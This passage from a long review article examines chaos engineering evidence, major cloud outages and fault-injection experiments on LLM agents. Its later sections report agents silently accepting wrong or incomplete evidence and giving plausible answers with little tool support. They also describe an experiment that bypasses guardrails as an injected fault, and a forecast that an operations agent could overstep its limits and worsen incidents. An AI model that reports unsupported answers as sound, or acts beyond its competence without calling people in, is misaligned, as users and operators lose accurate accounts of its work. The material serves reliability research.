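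When engineers simulated the failure of a zone, the whole team was surprised that Amazon's service kept starting replacement tasks in the broken zone. The tasks failed and started again, leaving about a third of the system's capacity missing. Adedeji writes that a code review would not have found this, but the remedy was partly a setting that spreads tasks across healthy zones, and a reviewer who knew of the setting might have asked about it. The article is also inconsistent, because its opening summary attributes the loop to the same rebalancing feature that the main text recommends as the fix.

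### What the wider literature measures

*Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) covers 96 academic papers and practitioners' blogs and reports from January 2016 to April 2024. Searches of four academic databases returned 1,481 records, or 374 after removing duplicates. The reviewers kept 47 of these and added two from Google Scholar. They found the 47 practitioner sources by searching Google, reading at least the first ten pages of results and keeping those that met their standards for authority, method and date.

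The benefits listed include better preparation, less downtime, faster recovery and closer cooperation between teams. Most of the "challenges" in the review are problems that chaos engineering is supposed to solve, such as unexpected failures and poor communication. Obstacles to the practice itself include the time manual experiments take, the human error they introduce, and inconsistent test conditions that can create false confidence.

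The review counts how many sources mention each activity and pairs the activity with a benefit. For example, it cites 33 sources for choosing critical components to test and lists reduced downtime as a benefit, but those sources did not necessarily measure a reduction. The reviewers list about 20 sources under scalability but only four under "effectiveness", which they define as whether the tests produce meaningful insights. The financial figures in the introduction, such as $669 million in losses from outages at 38 cloud providers, show that outages are expensive but not that experiments prevent them.

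Practitioners report measured improvements, but these are hard to interpret. In *Executing Chaos Engineering in Production at a Critical Financial Institution*, Siqueira and Marques (2026) report that their programme at the Brazilian bank Bradesco exposed ten hidden vulnerabilities and cut the average time to detect a problem by 73 percent. The programme also introduced five new metrics, and better monitoring alone could have shortened detection. The bank had no comparison group to separate the effect of monitoring from that of fault injection.

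In *The Business Case for Chaos Engineering*, Basiri and colleagues at Netflix describe a method for estimating the financial return. They identify two main costs, the team (four full-time engineers at Netflix) and the harm that experiments cause, which they expect to be orders of magnitude smaller than the harm from the outages prevented. Suppose a team costs $1 million a year, its experiments do $100,000 of harm and a typical outage costs $1 million. If the team prevents two outages, the return is 82 percent. If it prevents only one, the company loses 9 percent. The number of prevented outages is hard to estimate because nobody observes them, so the result depends mainly on a judgement about past incidents. Basiri and colleagues also advise engineers to tell a good story, because figures alone may not persuade executives.

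The extent of adoption is uncertain too. Basiri and colleagues name more than 20 organisations that attended a meeting of practitioners, including Google, Microsoft and Visa, but an attendance list cannot show what share of companies run experiments or how many have stopped. A tool vendor's survey of its own customers would have the same weakness. An independent survey would need to sample companies whether or not they had shown interest in chaos engineering.

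### How far to trust the case reports

The first-hand accounts are good evidence that drills can find problems nobody foresaw. Krishnan helped run the exercises and explains how each backup failed, and Google had little to gain from revealing that only one employee could find its emergency plan. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how often drills find such problems, or of whether drills reduce outages, because people are less likely to give conference talks about drills in which everything works, and a company that suffers an outage after years of drills has reasons not to discuss those drills.

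Selective publication could make drills look successful even if they had no effect. Suppose 40 multi-region companies hold drills, and half would survive a regional outage with or without the practice. When the outage comes, 20 companies can truthfully report that they drilled and survived. If the other 20 publish nothing, every published report will describe a success.

Comparing a company's outages before and after it starts drills is also misleading. Adedeji writes that most serious programmes in finance begin after a bad incident, and Robbins recalls that a few big outages made Amazon more receptive to GameDay. A better year is likely to follow an unusually bad one even if the company changes nothing. Companies that hold drills were probably also more reliable than others to begin with. Adedeji advises teams to have good monitoring, a practised incident response and load testing before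 they start, and Basiri and colleagues tell engineers to inject only faults they expect the system to survive.

A large company could remove much of this bias by choosing at random which teams start drills this year and which start next year, then comparing their incidents in the meantime. Google's teams joined its programme over several years, so its records may already allow a rough version of that comparison. It would be imperfect because the teams most willing to take part were those that had investigated earlier outages without assigning blame, and such teams may have had fewer outages anyway.

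## What real outages show about the experiments

Companies choose which drills and experiments to describe, so published accounts are a biased sample. Records of real failures provide a separate check. If injected faults rarely resemble the events that bring systems down, even a well-run experiment gives little reassurance.

### Small errors, badly handled

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five data storage and processing systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Two researchers examined each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of them. The team classified 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data.

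In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. In one MapReduce failure, the error handler contained only a logging statement and a comment reading "TODO". A rare restart triggered the error, and jobs hung on a cluster of 4,000 machines. Only 25 percent of the less severe failures involved bad error handling.

These results support fault injection, which forces a system to run error-handling code that ordinary traffic seldom reaches. Three machines were also enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures, and 90 percent needed no more than three events, much like the pattern in the NIST studies.

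But 77 percent of the failures needed more than one event, and the order mattered in 88 percent of those. In one case, a user uploaded a block of data to HDFS while only one storage server was running, so HDFS put the block in a queue for copying. The user then added to the block, which changed its version number, but the queue kept the old number. When a second server started, the first did not send it a copy because the version numbers did not match, so the data remained on a single machine. None of these three events is a fault, so a tool that only crashes servers would not have caused the failure.

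An unreachable server, the fault that chaos tools inject most readily, was necessary in only 24 percent of the failures. An experiment in production supplies some of the other events without anyone planning it:

| Event needed for the failure | Share of failures | Would a typical chaos experiment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a service | 58% | Sometimes, when a replacement server starts |
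| A client writing data | 32% | Yes, from ordinary traffic |
| An unreachable server | 24% | Yes, by injecting the fault |
| A configuration change | 23% | Seldom |
| Adding a server | 15% | Sometimes, if the system adds capacity in response |
| Corrupted data | 3% | Seldom |

Simpler methods could have found many of the same bugs. Developers could reproduce 77 percent of the failures with a unit test, a short automated check that needs no live system. In 35 percent of the catastrophic failures, the error handler contained an obvious mistake, such as doing nothing or shutting down the whole cluster for any error. In another 23 percent, any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed the bug. Yuan and colleagues wrote Aspirator, a program that scans code for the obvious mistakes. It scanned each of nine systems in less than 15 seconds and reported 121 bugs and 379 bad practices in total,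 along with 115 false alarms.

About a third of the catastrophic failures were harder to foresee. For example, a client with faulty memory reported almost every block it read as corrupt. HDFS accepted the reports and marked good data as permanently lost.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that injecting errors into a whole running system would find most of the remaining bugs, because the system must first reach a rare state in which the error does harm. Hadoop's developers already had an error injection tool, which had probably missed these failures. The researchers recommend starting from each error handler and writing a test that reaches it.

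The 92 percent figure leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, since these never became failure reports, so it does not show that error handling usually fails. The sample also came from databases of software bugs, which contain few misconfigurations. In *Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bug Analysis and Detection for Cloud Systems*, Dong, Hua and colleagues studied 48 failures in which hardware slowed down without stopping, and found that existing testing tools detect the underlying bugs poorly.

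### Failures between systems that work correctly

Two systems can each follow their own specification and still fail together. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) found in *Fail through the Cracks* that such failures caused 11 of 55 cloud incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In one, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that Google's user identity system was using no resources. The quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the identity system's quota, which disrupted Gmail and YouTube. The median incident lasted 106 minutes.

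Public reports gave few technical details, so Tang and colleagues also studied 120 cases from seven open-source systems. They argue that chaos engineering suits a different problem, in which one system becomes unavailable and another handles the loss badly. To expose a mismatch between two available systems, a test has to trigger a faulty interaction between them. The team built a tool that tests two data-processing systems, Spark and Hive, together before release. It found 15 new discrepancies, nine of which the developers acknowledged.

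The distinction is less sharp in some of their own examples. Flink, another data-processing system, asks a resource manager called YARN for computing capacity. It repeated its request every half second and added the amount it was still waiting for. When YARN took longer than that to respond, the total grew to more than 4,000 requests and overloaded YARN. An experimenter who delayed YARN's replies by a second could have found this problem. However, Spark jobs failed on compressed files because HDFS reports their size as −1 and Spark rejects negative sizes. Injecting a delay or crash would not have revealed that cause.

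### Overloads that outlast their cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for overloads that continue after their original cause is gone. In a 2021 blog post, Brooker praised the work but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in fields such as control systems and health care already knew about similar problems.

Suppose clients send 800 new requests a second to a server that can answer 1,000, and retry each failed request up to twice. A brief slowdown causes some requests to fail, and the retries overload the server. It then spends much of its time on requests whose clients have stopped waiting, and produces only 300 useful answers a second.

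Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail. If each attempt has the same chance of failing, a request fails completely with probability *p*³, and clients make 1 + *p* + *p*² attempts per request on average. Therefore:

- 800 × (1 − *p*³) = 300, so *p* is about 0.855
- 800 × (1 + *p* + *p*²) is about 2,070 attempts a second

After the slowdown ends, the server still receives twice as many attempts as it can handle, so the overload continues. About 85 percent of attempts fail, and five in eight requests fail despite the retries.

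The same system would recover if overload wasted no work. Even if every request used all three attempts, or 2,400 attempts a second, the server would still answer 1,000 of those attempts. Fewer failures would mean fewer retries, so the rate would fall to about 1,540, then 1,180, then 940 attempts a second, the last of which is below capacity. The failure in this example therefore requires both retries and wasted work.

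Ending the overload can require a large cut in traffic. If the operators turn off retries, the server receives 800 attempts a second and recovers. If they leave retries on and turn users away instead, they have to admit fewer than about 460 new requests a second, which is less than half of what the server can normally answer.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace these failures to components whose attempts to recover disturb one another. A client that retries a request lengthens the server's queue, and the server then wastes time on duplicates. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that serving original requests before retries can eliminate the problem. They also describe an incident at a gaming company in which the number of active servers kept oscillating, so looking only for overload would miss some cases.

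A queue can make an overload permanent too. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that handles ten requests a second for clients that wait five seconds. For ten minutes they tripled the usual load of five requests a second, then returned it to normal. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still failing half an hour later. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, but one of 150 takes 15 seconds, by which time every client has given up.

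In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 probable or possible metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable, including the DynamoDB failure of September 2015.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a system is safe from such failures if its normal load is low enough. In the retry example, clients can triple the load and overload can cut useful output to 30 percent, so their formula gives a safe load of 1,000 × 0.3 / 3 = 100 requests a second. This limit is cautious, and meeting it would take eight servers instead of one, which helps explain why companies accept the risk.

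### Why an automatic stop may come too late

Platforms like Netflix's limit harm by ending an experiment when users start to suffer. This works only if the system recovers once the fault is gone. Huang and colleagues tested this on a database with three copies. Clients waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers briefly took processor time away from the main server:

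| Processor time removed | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, useful output fell by about 90 percent and stayed there. Removing the fault one second earlier prevented this. Netflix's automatic stops took about a minute or longer, which would have been far too slow. Netflix's experiments are probably too small to cause this kind of overload, and therefore to reveal it.

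A planned load test at Twitter caused a metastable failure in a mature, well-tuned service. After the load peaked, the service's success rate began to fall, and operators started reducing the load 35 minutes later. The success rate was still falling even when the load was more than 20 percent below its level before the peak. Further reductions eventually stopped the decline, but the success rate stayed below its target until operators restarted the service. Long queues had filled the memory, and the software spent so much time freeing memory that jobs ran more slowly and the queues grew.

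Engineers who run experiments large enough to overload a shared service need a tested way to turn off retries, reject traffic or restart servers. They also need to watch queues and retries, since waiting for users to see errors may take too long.

Testing alone is also a poor way to search for these failures. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, consider testing infeasible unless engineers first narrow down the settings and loads to try. They use a mathematical model to find risky combinations in seconds, check those in a simulation, and save tests on the real system for the most promising cases.

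*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) looks for self-sustaining failure loops by combining the results of smaller experiments. If one test shows that fault A causes fault B, and another shows that B causes A, the tool checks whether both could happen under the same conditions. It found 15 such failures in HDFS, HBase, OZone and Flink, and developers have confirmed five of them.

The researchers also analysed an AWS outage of July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a cluster manager restarted some servers and moved their data to others. A bug gave a few servers too many small pieces of data, which made their status reports so large that they arrived late. The manager marked those servers as unhealthy and moved the data again, which caused the same problem elsewhere. Qian and colleagues say that a test injecting an ordinary server crash would have exposed this loop before release, but only if it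 had included enough small pieces of data.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

On 29 May 2025 Google added a check to Service Control, the program that enforces quotas and policies for Google Cloud. Engineers released it one region at a time, but the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google reported that the data reached every region within seconds (quoted in Willison, 2025). Service Control tried to use a value that did not exist, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

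Google had built a "red button" to turn off the new check, according to the copy of its report on Ventrata's status page. But the check's code had no proper error handling, and no feature flag that would have let engineers enable it gradually. In an early statement reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google said most regions recovered within two hours once it had bypassed the check. One large region took much longer because the policy database became overloaded. BestHub's summary of the report attributes the overload to many tasks restarting together without randomised backoff.

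An experiment that shut down Service Control in one region could have shown how other services behaved without it, but it would not have found the bug, which needed a policy with a blank field. A unit test with such a policy would have been the easiest way to find it. Engineers would have had to restart all of Service Control in a large region at once to expose the slow recovery, because a few restarts would not have overloaded the database.

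### Amazon's eastern region, October 2025

The outage that began late on 19 October 2025 started in the system that manages DynamoDB's network addresses. A program called the Planner writes plans for distributing traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. The copies run independently in different zones so that the system can survive the loss of one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

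1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted old plans, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty, and no Enactor could repair it.

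Engineers restored the address records after about two and a half hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to keep the leases active. Many leases expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB returned, the program had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished. The retries then added to its queue. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this failure. Its engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the program's machines.

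New virtual servers then started before their network settings had arrived. Health checks on load balancers failed even when the equipment was healthy, and a failover mechanism removed working capacity. Engineers stopped the resulting connection errors by turning the mechanism off.

Delaying one Enactor could have exposed the first problem without any other injected fault, because the other programs were already producing and deleting plans. But the delay had to be long and the overwrite had to come just before the deletion, so the test might have needed many attempts or a tool that controls timing. A brief loss of DynamoDB would not have reproduced the lease problem, which depended on a long outage and a very large number of servers. AWS already ran tests at scale and is adding some that exercise lease recovery.

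Amazon's support site failed in a way that many experiments would have missed. The site moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass an account data system if that system returned errors. The account system instead returned invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers. An experiment that injected only errors would have triggered the bypass and appeared to succeed.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

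Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring software reads a list of the request traits it uses, called features, from a file that a database query regenerates every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions, partly to improve security and reliability, and the query then returned duplicate entries. According to Cloudflare (2025), the software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200, which the new file exceeded. (The company also says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120.) The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software did not handle the resulting error and crashed.

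At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers initially suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down too, by coincidence. Most traffic returned about three hours after the first errors, when engineers installed an older file. A backlog of logins and retries then overwhelmed the customer dashboard.

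A standard experiment could have made the bot-scoring software fail for a small share of traffic, to check whether websites would still load. Uber tests its non-critical services this way. The experiment would have exposed the most damaging dependency without anyone having to foresee the duplicate entries. Giving the software an oversized file on a test machine would also have exposed it. The older version of the traffic software had a different problem: it kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors. An experimenter who watched only for errors would have missed this.

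Bad data started two of the three outages, and a delay started the third. In each case, a backlog of work slowed at least part of the recovery. None of the outages began with a crashed server. Companies like these lose servers all the time, so their defences against crashes are tested often.

### When defences cause the outage

In 2017 Hochstein conjectured that once a system is reliable, the parts meant to keep it reliable become a cause of its major incidents. Hochstein (2026) returns to the idea in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, citing the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as aviation examples. Bronson and colleagues similarly say that metastable failures often come from features that improve efficiency or reliability.

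The Amazon outage fits the conjecture well, because the independent Enactors and the automatic failover were both meant to keep the service running. The Google outage is harder to classify. The faulty code enforced quotas, which can protect a service from overload, but Google's report mainly describes missing defences. At Cloudflare, a memory limit caused a crash when a file was too large, though the underlying mistake was in the query. If "defence" covers quotas, memory limits and permissions, almost any outage at a large company will involve one.

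Isaacs and colleagues, writing from inside AWS, take the opposing view that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or reduce the vast majority of cloud failures. This is compatible with Hochstein's conjecture. Suppose a service with no defences would have 1,000 major outages in a decade, and its defences prevent 995 of them but cause ten others. The defences would then be responsible for two-thirds of the 15 remaining outages, but removing them would raise the total to 1,000.

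The available data are not enough to determine how strong the effect is. AWS commits to publishing summaries only of events with broad and significant impact, so readers cannot compare them with minor incidents. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues analysed 412 failures involving programs that automate cloud operations. They report that such programs largely prevent human mistakes, but a collection of failures cannot show how many mistakes the programs prevented.

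A proper test would need a company's records of incidents of every size and counts of how often each defence worked. Reviewers who did not know how severe each incident became would decide whether a defence started it, prolonged it or failed to stop it. If Hochstein is right, defences should start a larger share of major incidents than of minor ones, and that share should grow as the service becomes more reliable. Engineers could also turn off one defence for a random part of the traffic during a test and compare recovery times with and without it.

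In August 2026 Hochstein extended the argument to AI agents that run operations. He was responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that agents should respond to alerts first and call a person only when they cannot fix the problem. Hochstein expects agents to handle many incidents successfully, but he worries about a complicated incident in which an agent does not recognise its limits and makes the problem worse. The people taking over would then have to understand both the original problem and what the agent had done, perhaps while it was still making changes.

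This is a forecast, and Hochstein cites no outage of that kind. Companies could test it by randomly assigning similar incidents to agents or people and recording how often the first responder's actions made things worse. Average repair times would not be enough, because an agent could be faster in nearly every incident and still turn a few small ones into major outages.

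## Fault-injection experiments on AI agents

Several groups injected faults into AI agents in 2025 and 2026 to see how the agents would cope, mostly on test tasks with known correct outcomes.

### Where a fault can enter

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. In a multi-agent system, one agent's reply also becomes part of another agent's input.

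An experimenter can interfere with an agent's exchanges with its model, its tools or other agents. AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues presented in 2026, alters the model's replies before they reach the agent. In *ChaosLLM* (2025), Iannillo alters the results that tools return. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can drop a message between agents or delay a model's response. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues also send tasks to the wrong agent and override guardrails, the checks that should block forbidden requests.

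Memory is harder to separate from an agent's other components because short-term memory is largely the conversation. A false tool result stays there, and the model rereads it at every later step. Zhang, Li and colleagues also overload this memory by adding an oversized response. Some agents also keep a separate long-term store, but Iannillo's experiments did not inject faults into it.

Ordinary services exchange data in fixed formats, so a program can reject a message with a missing field. Agents often exchange prose, which has no required fields. Suppose a research agent reports that a supplier is cheap and reliable but has just lost its export licence. If the last clause is lost, the rest is still grammatical and reads as a recommendation. Network software can check that data arrived undamaged, but it cannot detect a clause that was already missing from the sender's text.

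### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks included using shopping and administration websites, repairing software and doing office work. They used three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and arranged the agents in three layouts:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
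- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** the sequential chain, plus a second route that takes the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

The main experiment had seven conditions. One had no fault, and in another the request to the worker was lost. In the other five, the evidence being handed off was lost, late, out of date, corrupted or incomplete. With three repetitions of each case, there were 18,900 runs, and 15,882 of the planned faults reached their target.

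Of the runs with a fault, 80.2 percent failed, including some on tasks that the agents would have failed anyway. Zhou and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the tasks that succeeded in a matching run without a fault. The sequential and hierarchical layouts still failed about 97 percent of these tasks, and the flat layout failed between 37 and 62 percent, depending on the model.

Some of the failures were silent, meaning that the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The records were complete enough to check this for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total, and 20.7 percent of those were silent. The share depended heavily on the fault:

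| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
| Corrupted evidence | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

A missing message is easy to notice because it leaves an agent waiting, but an agent can keep working from an incomplete one. In one run on a Reddit-like site, the worker's message lost three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier still accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the remaining evidence didn't support it. The 76.2 percent therefore includes at least some runs in which a user would have received the right answer. The missing evidence may not matter to someone looking up a book title, but it would matter to an auditor.

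### Why the flat layout did better

Under these faults, the flat layout completed 53.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for the sequential layout and 3.2 percent for the hierarchical one. Nearly all of the advantage came from the second route. Switching to the flat layout raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the evidence handoff was lost, but changed it by less than one point for earlier faults, before the two routes separate.

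The size of the overall gap therefore depends on where the researchers injected the faults. Five of the six fault conditions targeted the one stage where the flat layout has a spare route, and the copy on that route left the worker before the fault could affect it. If the researchers had damaged only requests, they would have found almost no difference between the layouts. In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues extended the fault to every route that carried evidence, and the flat layout failed all 18 runs.

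Someone using lineage-driven fault injection, which looks for sets of faults that block every route to a good result, would have predicted this pattern from a diagram of the system. The experiment confirms that agents, like servers, benefit from a spare route, and it measures how much the agents benefit.

The results from the administration website were less predictable. The table shows how often DeepSeek still succeeded after a message was lost at each stage:

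| Layout | Request lost | Tool result lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

Agents on this site browse in a loop, so they may come across lost information again. Agents lost a tool result in 110 runs with the sequential and hierarchical layouts. In 82 of these runs they later received another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. Browsing was over by the time of the evidence handoff, and no agent went back to look again. On the Reddit-like site and in the software and office tasks, every run that lost a request or a tool result failed.

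The most harmful fault also changed with the task. In the flat layout, corrupted evidence caused 99.6 percent of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1 percent of software repairs. Incomplete evidence caused 53.0 percent of shopping tasks and all software repairs to fail. The fault interacts with the way each task uses evidence, so a team that ranked these two faults by severity on one kind of task would have them in the wrong order for the other.

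The spare route barely reduced silent failures. Among runs with complete records, the failure rate fell from 94.6 percent in the sequential layout to 32.1 percent in the flat layout, which has the spare route. But silent failures fell only from 17.6 to 16.6 percent of runs, so they made up over half of the remaining failures. Engineers who added a spare route and monitored only visible breakdowns would overestimate how much of the problem they had solved.

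Measuring only whether tasks are completed can miss errors that agents make. In one set of flat-layout runs, every task with a fault succeeded, but an agent had accepted wrong evidence in 97.2 percent of them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9 percent of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 32.1 percent, but none of the first group. Resending corrupted evidence did not help, because the agents needed to fetch it again from the original source.

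### Damaged replies from the model

AgentChaos injects faults one step earlier, in the model's replies. It can replace a reply with an error, a timeout or an empty reply, or it can cut the reply short, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. Each of these six faults can affect the reply's text or its tool requests, and can occur once, on every call, at random or on the first three calls, which makes 48 settings. Another 17 settings combine faults or vary their position, for a total of 65.

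The developers tested five agent systems with four models. The table shows how many percentage points four of the systems lost on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, averaged over the fault settings:

| How the agents work together | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Seed-1.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline (MapCoder) | 49.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| Debate (MAD) | 18.3 | 24.2 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
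| Conversation (AutoGen) | 21.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 15.4 |
| Repeated revision (EvoMAC) | 23.5 | 18.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 |

In the developers' figures, MapCoder is the most fragile system with all four models, but the order of the other three systems varies. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. These results do not support the claims on the project's page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, that the ranking is identical for all four models and that architecture determines robustness.

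MapCoder's agents plan, write and debug code in a fixed order, so a damaged plan affects every later step. A single early fault reduced the success rate of such pipelines by up to 84 percent. The fifth system, Mini-SE, lost less than one point, but the developers tested it only on different tasks, so it should not be ranked with the others.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems and found that stronger models were not always more robust. They considered a system's layout as decisive as the model it used.

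The most harmful fault in AgentChaos was cutting a reply short. Agents usually noticed a server error and tried again, but they passed on a shortened reply as though it were complete. Existing methods for diagnosing failures identified this fault in only 4.3 percent of cases.

Zhang, Li and colleagues studied diagnosis more broadly. They recorded 250 runs with one of ten faults and 25 without, then removed every sign of the injection and asked other models to name the fault. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right fault in 24.8 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. A record of the same task without a fault helped the models identify some types of fault, but not a bypassed guardrail. A bypassed guardrail appears in the log only as an approved request, so the reader has to know that the request should not have been approved.

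### Wrong answers from tools

Iannillo's experiments were small but show the pattern clearly. GPT-4, a smaller version of it and o3 answered five easy questions, such as what 150 euros is worth in dollars at a rate of 1.1. Iannillo broke the tools in five ways and ran each combination three times, which gives 45 runs for each fault:

| Fault in the tool | Correct | Wrong without warning | Timeout or error |
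|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled result | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Unreachable | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 |
| Never answers | 15 | 2 | 28 |

(Iannillo's text gives 26 rather than 24 for the slightly wrong results.) The agents often ignored a garbled result and worked out the answer themselves, but they tended to believe one that was only slightly wrong. Some successes had little to do with fault tolerance, because whenever an agent answered correctly after a tool was made unresponsive, it had not called that tool.

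One result resembles the broken fallbacks at Netflix. When the GPT-4 models couldn't reach the tool that gives the date, they assumed the year was 2023 and calculated from there. This fallback, which no developer had built, came from the models' training and produced confident but outdated answers.

These are old models doing arithmetic, but later agents had a similar weakness. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations, based on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini models, passed about 92 percent of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48 percent of tests in which a tool returned poor data.

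How much such averages mean depends partly on who chooses the faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) drew its faults from 57,240 public discussions of problems and changes in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of these faults, 71 percent were explicit errors, 19 percent were wrong or slightly altered results, and 10 percent were delays or missing responses.

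Researchers ran 25 tasks with two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Injected faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model retained no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer of its runs, 91.1 percent compared with 95.6 percent, though chance could explain that difference.

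The agents' mistakes explain only part of the fall in the score. In this mix, 91 percent of the faults were permanent, probably because people seldom report problems that go away. If the only tool with the necessary data stays broken, even a perfect agent cannot finish the task, and the best it can do is tell the user.

An agent gave a plausible answer with hardly any evidence from its tools in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and in 21 of the 450 matching runs where the tools worked. Without the fault-free runs for comparison, this behavior could have been mistaken for a reaction to broken tools.

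### Do agents that reflect recover better?

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares two ways of running an agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures and revises its approach, which might help it cope better with faults. Gupta tested both on booking, shopping and customer support tasks, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 percent) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67 percent). Reflexion also made more extra tool calls per fault, 1.8 against 1.2. Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler design, is more robust. That would be surprising, but a gap at least this large in recovery rates would appear about one time in eight if the two designs were equally good.

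Gupta also reports that faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10. The paper reports the same drops for reworded tasks, so these figures may not measure the effect of faults. The experiment is better evidence that reflection does not automatically help than that it does harm. Both models are also well behind current ones.

### Repeating an action that already happened

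Whenever the response to a tool call gets lost, agents face the same double payment problem as ordinary web services. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied this problem in the runtime, the program that carries out an agent's requests. The requests came from 96 replies that Xu had recorded earlier from glm-5-3-flash and deepseek-v4-1-flash. They were requests to add an alert, update a support ticket or change the status of a case.

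Xu either crashed the runtime just after an action or delivered the same request twice. Three simple versions of the runtime each repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. The full version never did, because it gave each action a fixed identifier and the receiving system would not carry out two requests with the same identifier. Repeating a request therefore had no further effect, a property engineers call idempotence.

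In a later test, Xu dropped or delayed the response instead. The simple versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never changed a case's status twice, because the receiving system checked the current status first and rejected the second request.

When Xu disabled the step in which the runtime queries the receiving system about unfinished actions, there were still no duplicates, but the runtime could not determine after any of the 100 crashes whether the action had taken place. With the step enabled, it could always determine this.

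A database engineer would expect these results, but a less obvious one came from a safeguard. The full runtime marked an action as complete only after saving a record as evidence. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unfinished in the runtime's records, even though their requests had already gone out. This is consistent with Hochstein's conjecture that the defences of reliable systems become a source of trouble.

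Xu ran more than 7,500 trials on each of two operating systems, but all of them reused 24 invented cases. The trials show in detail how one program behaves, but they do not test an agent's judgement because no model made any decisions.

### When the same error gets different reactions

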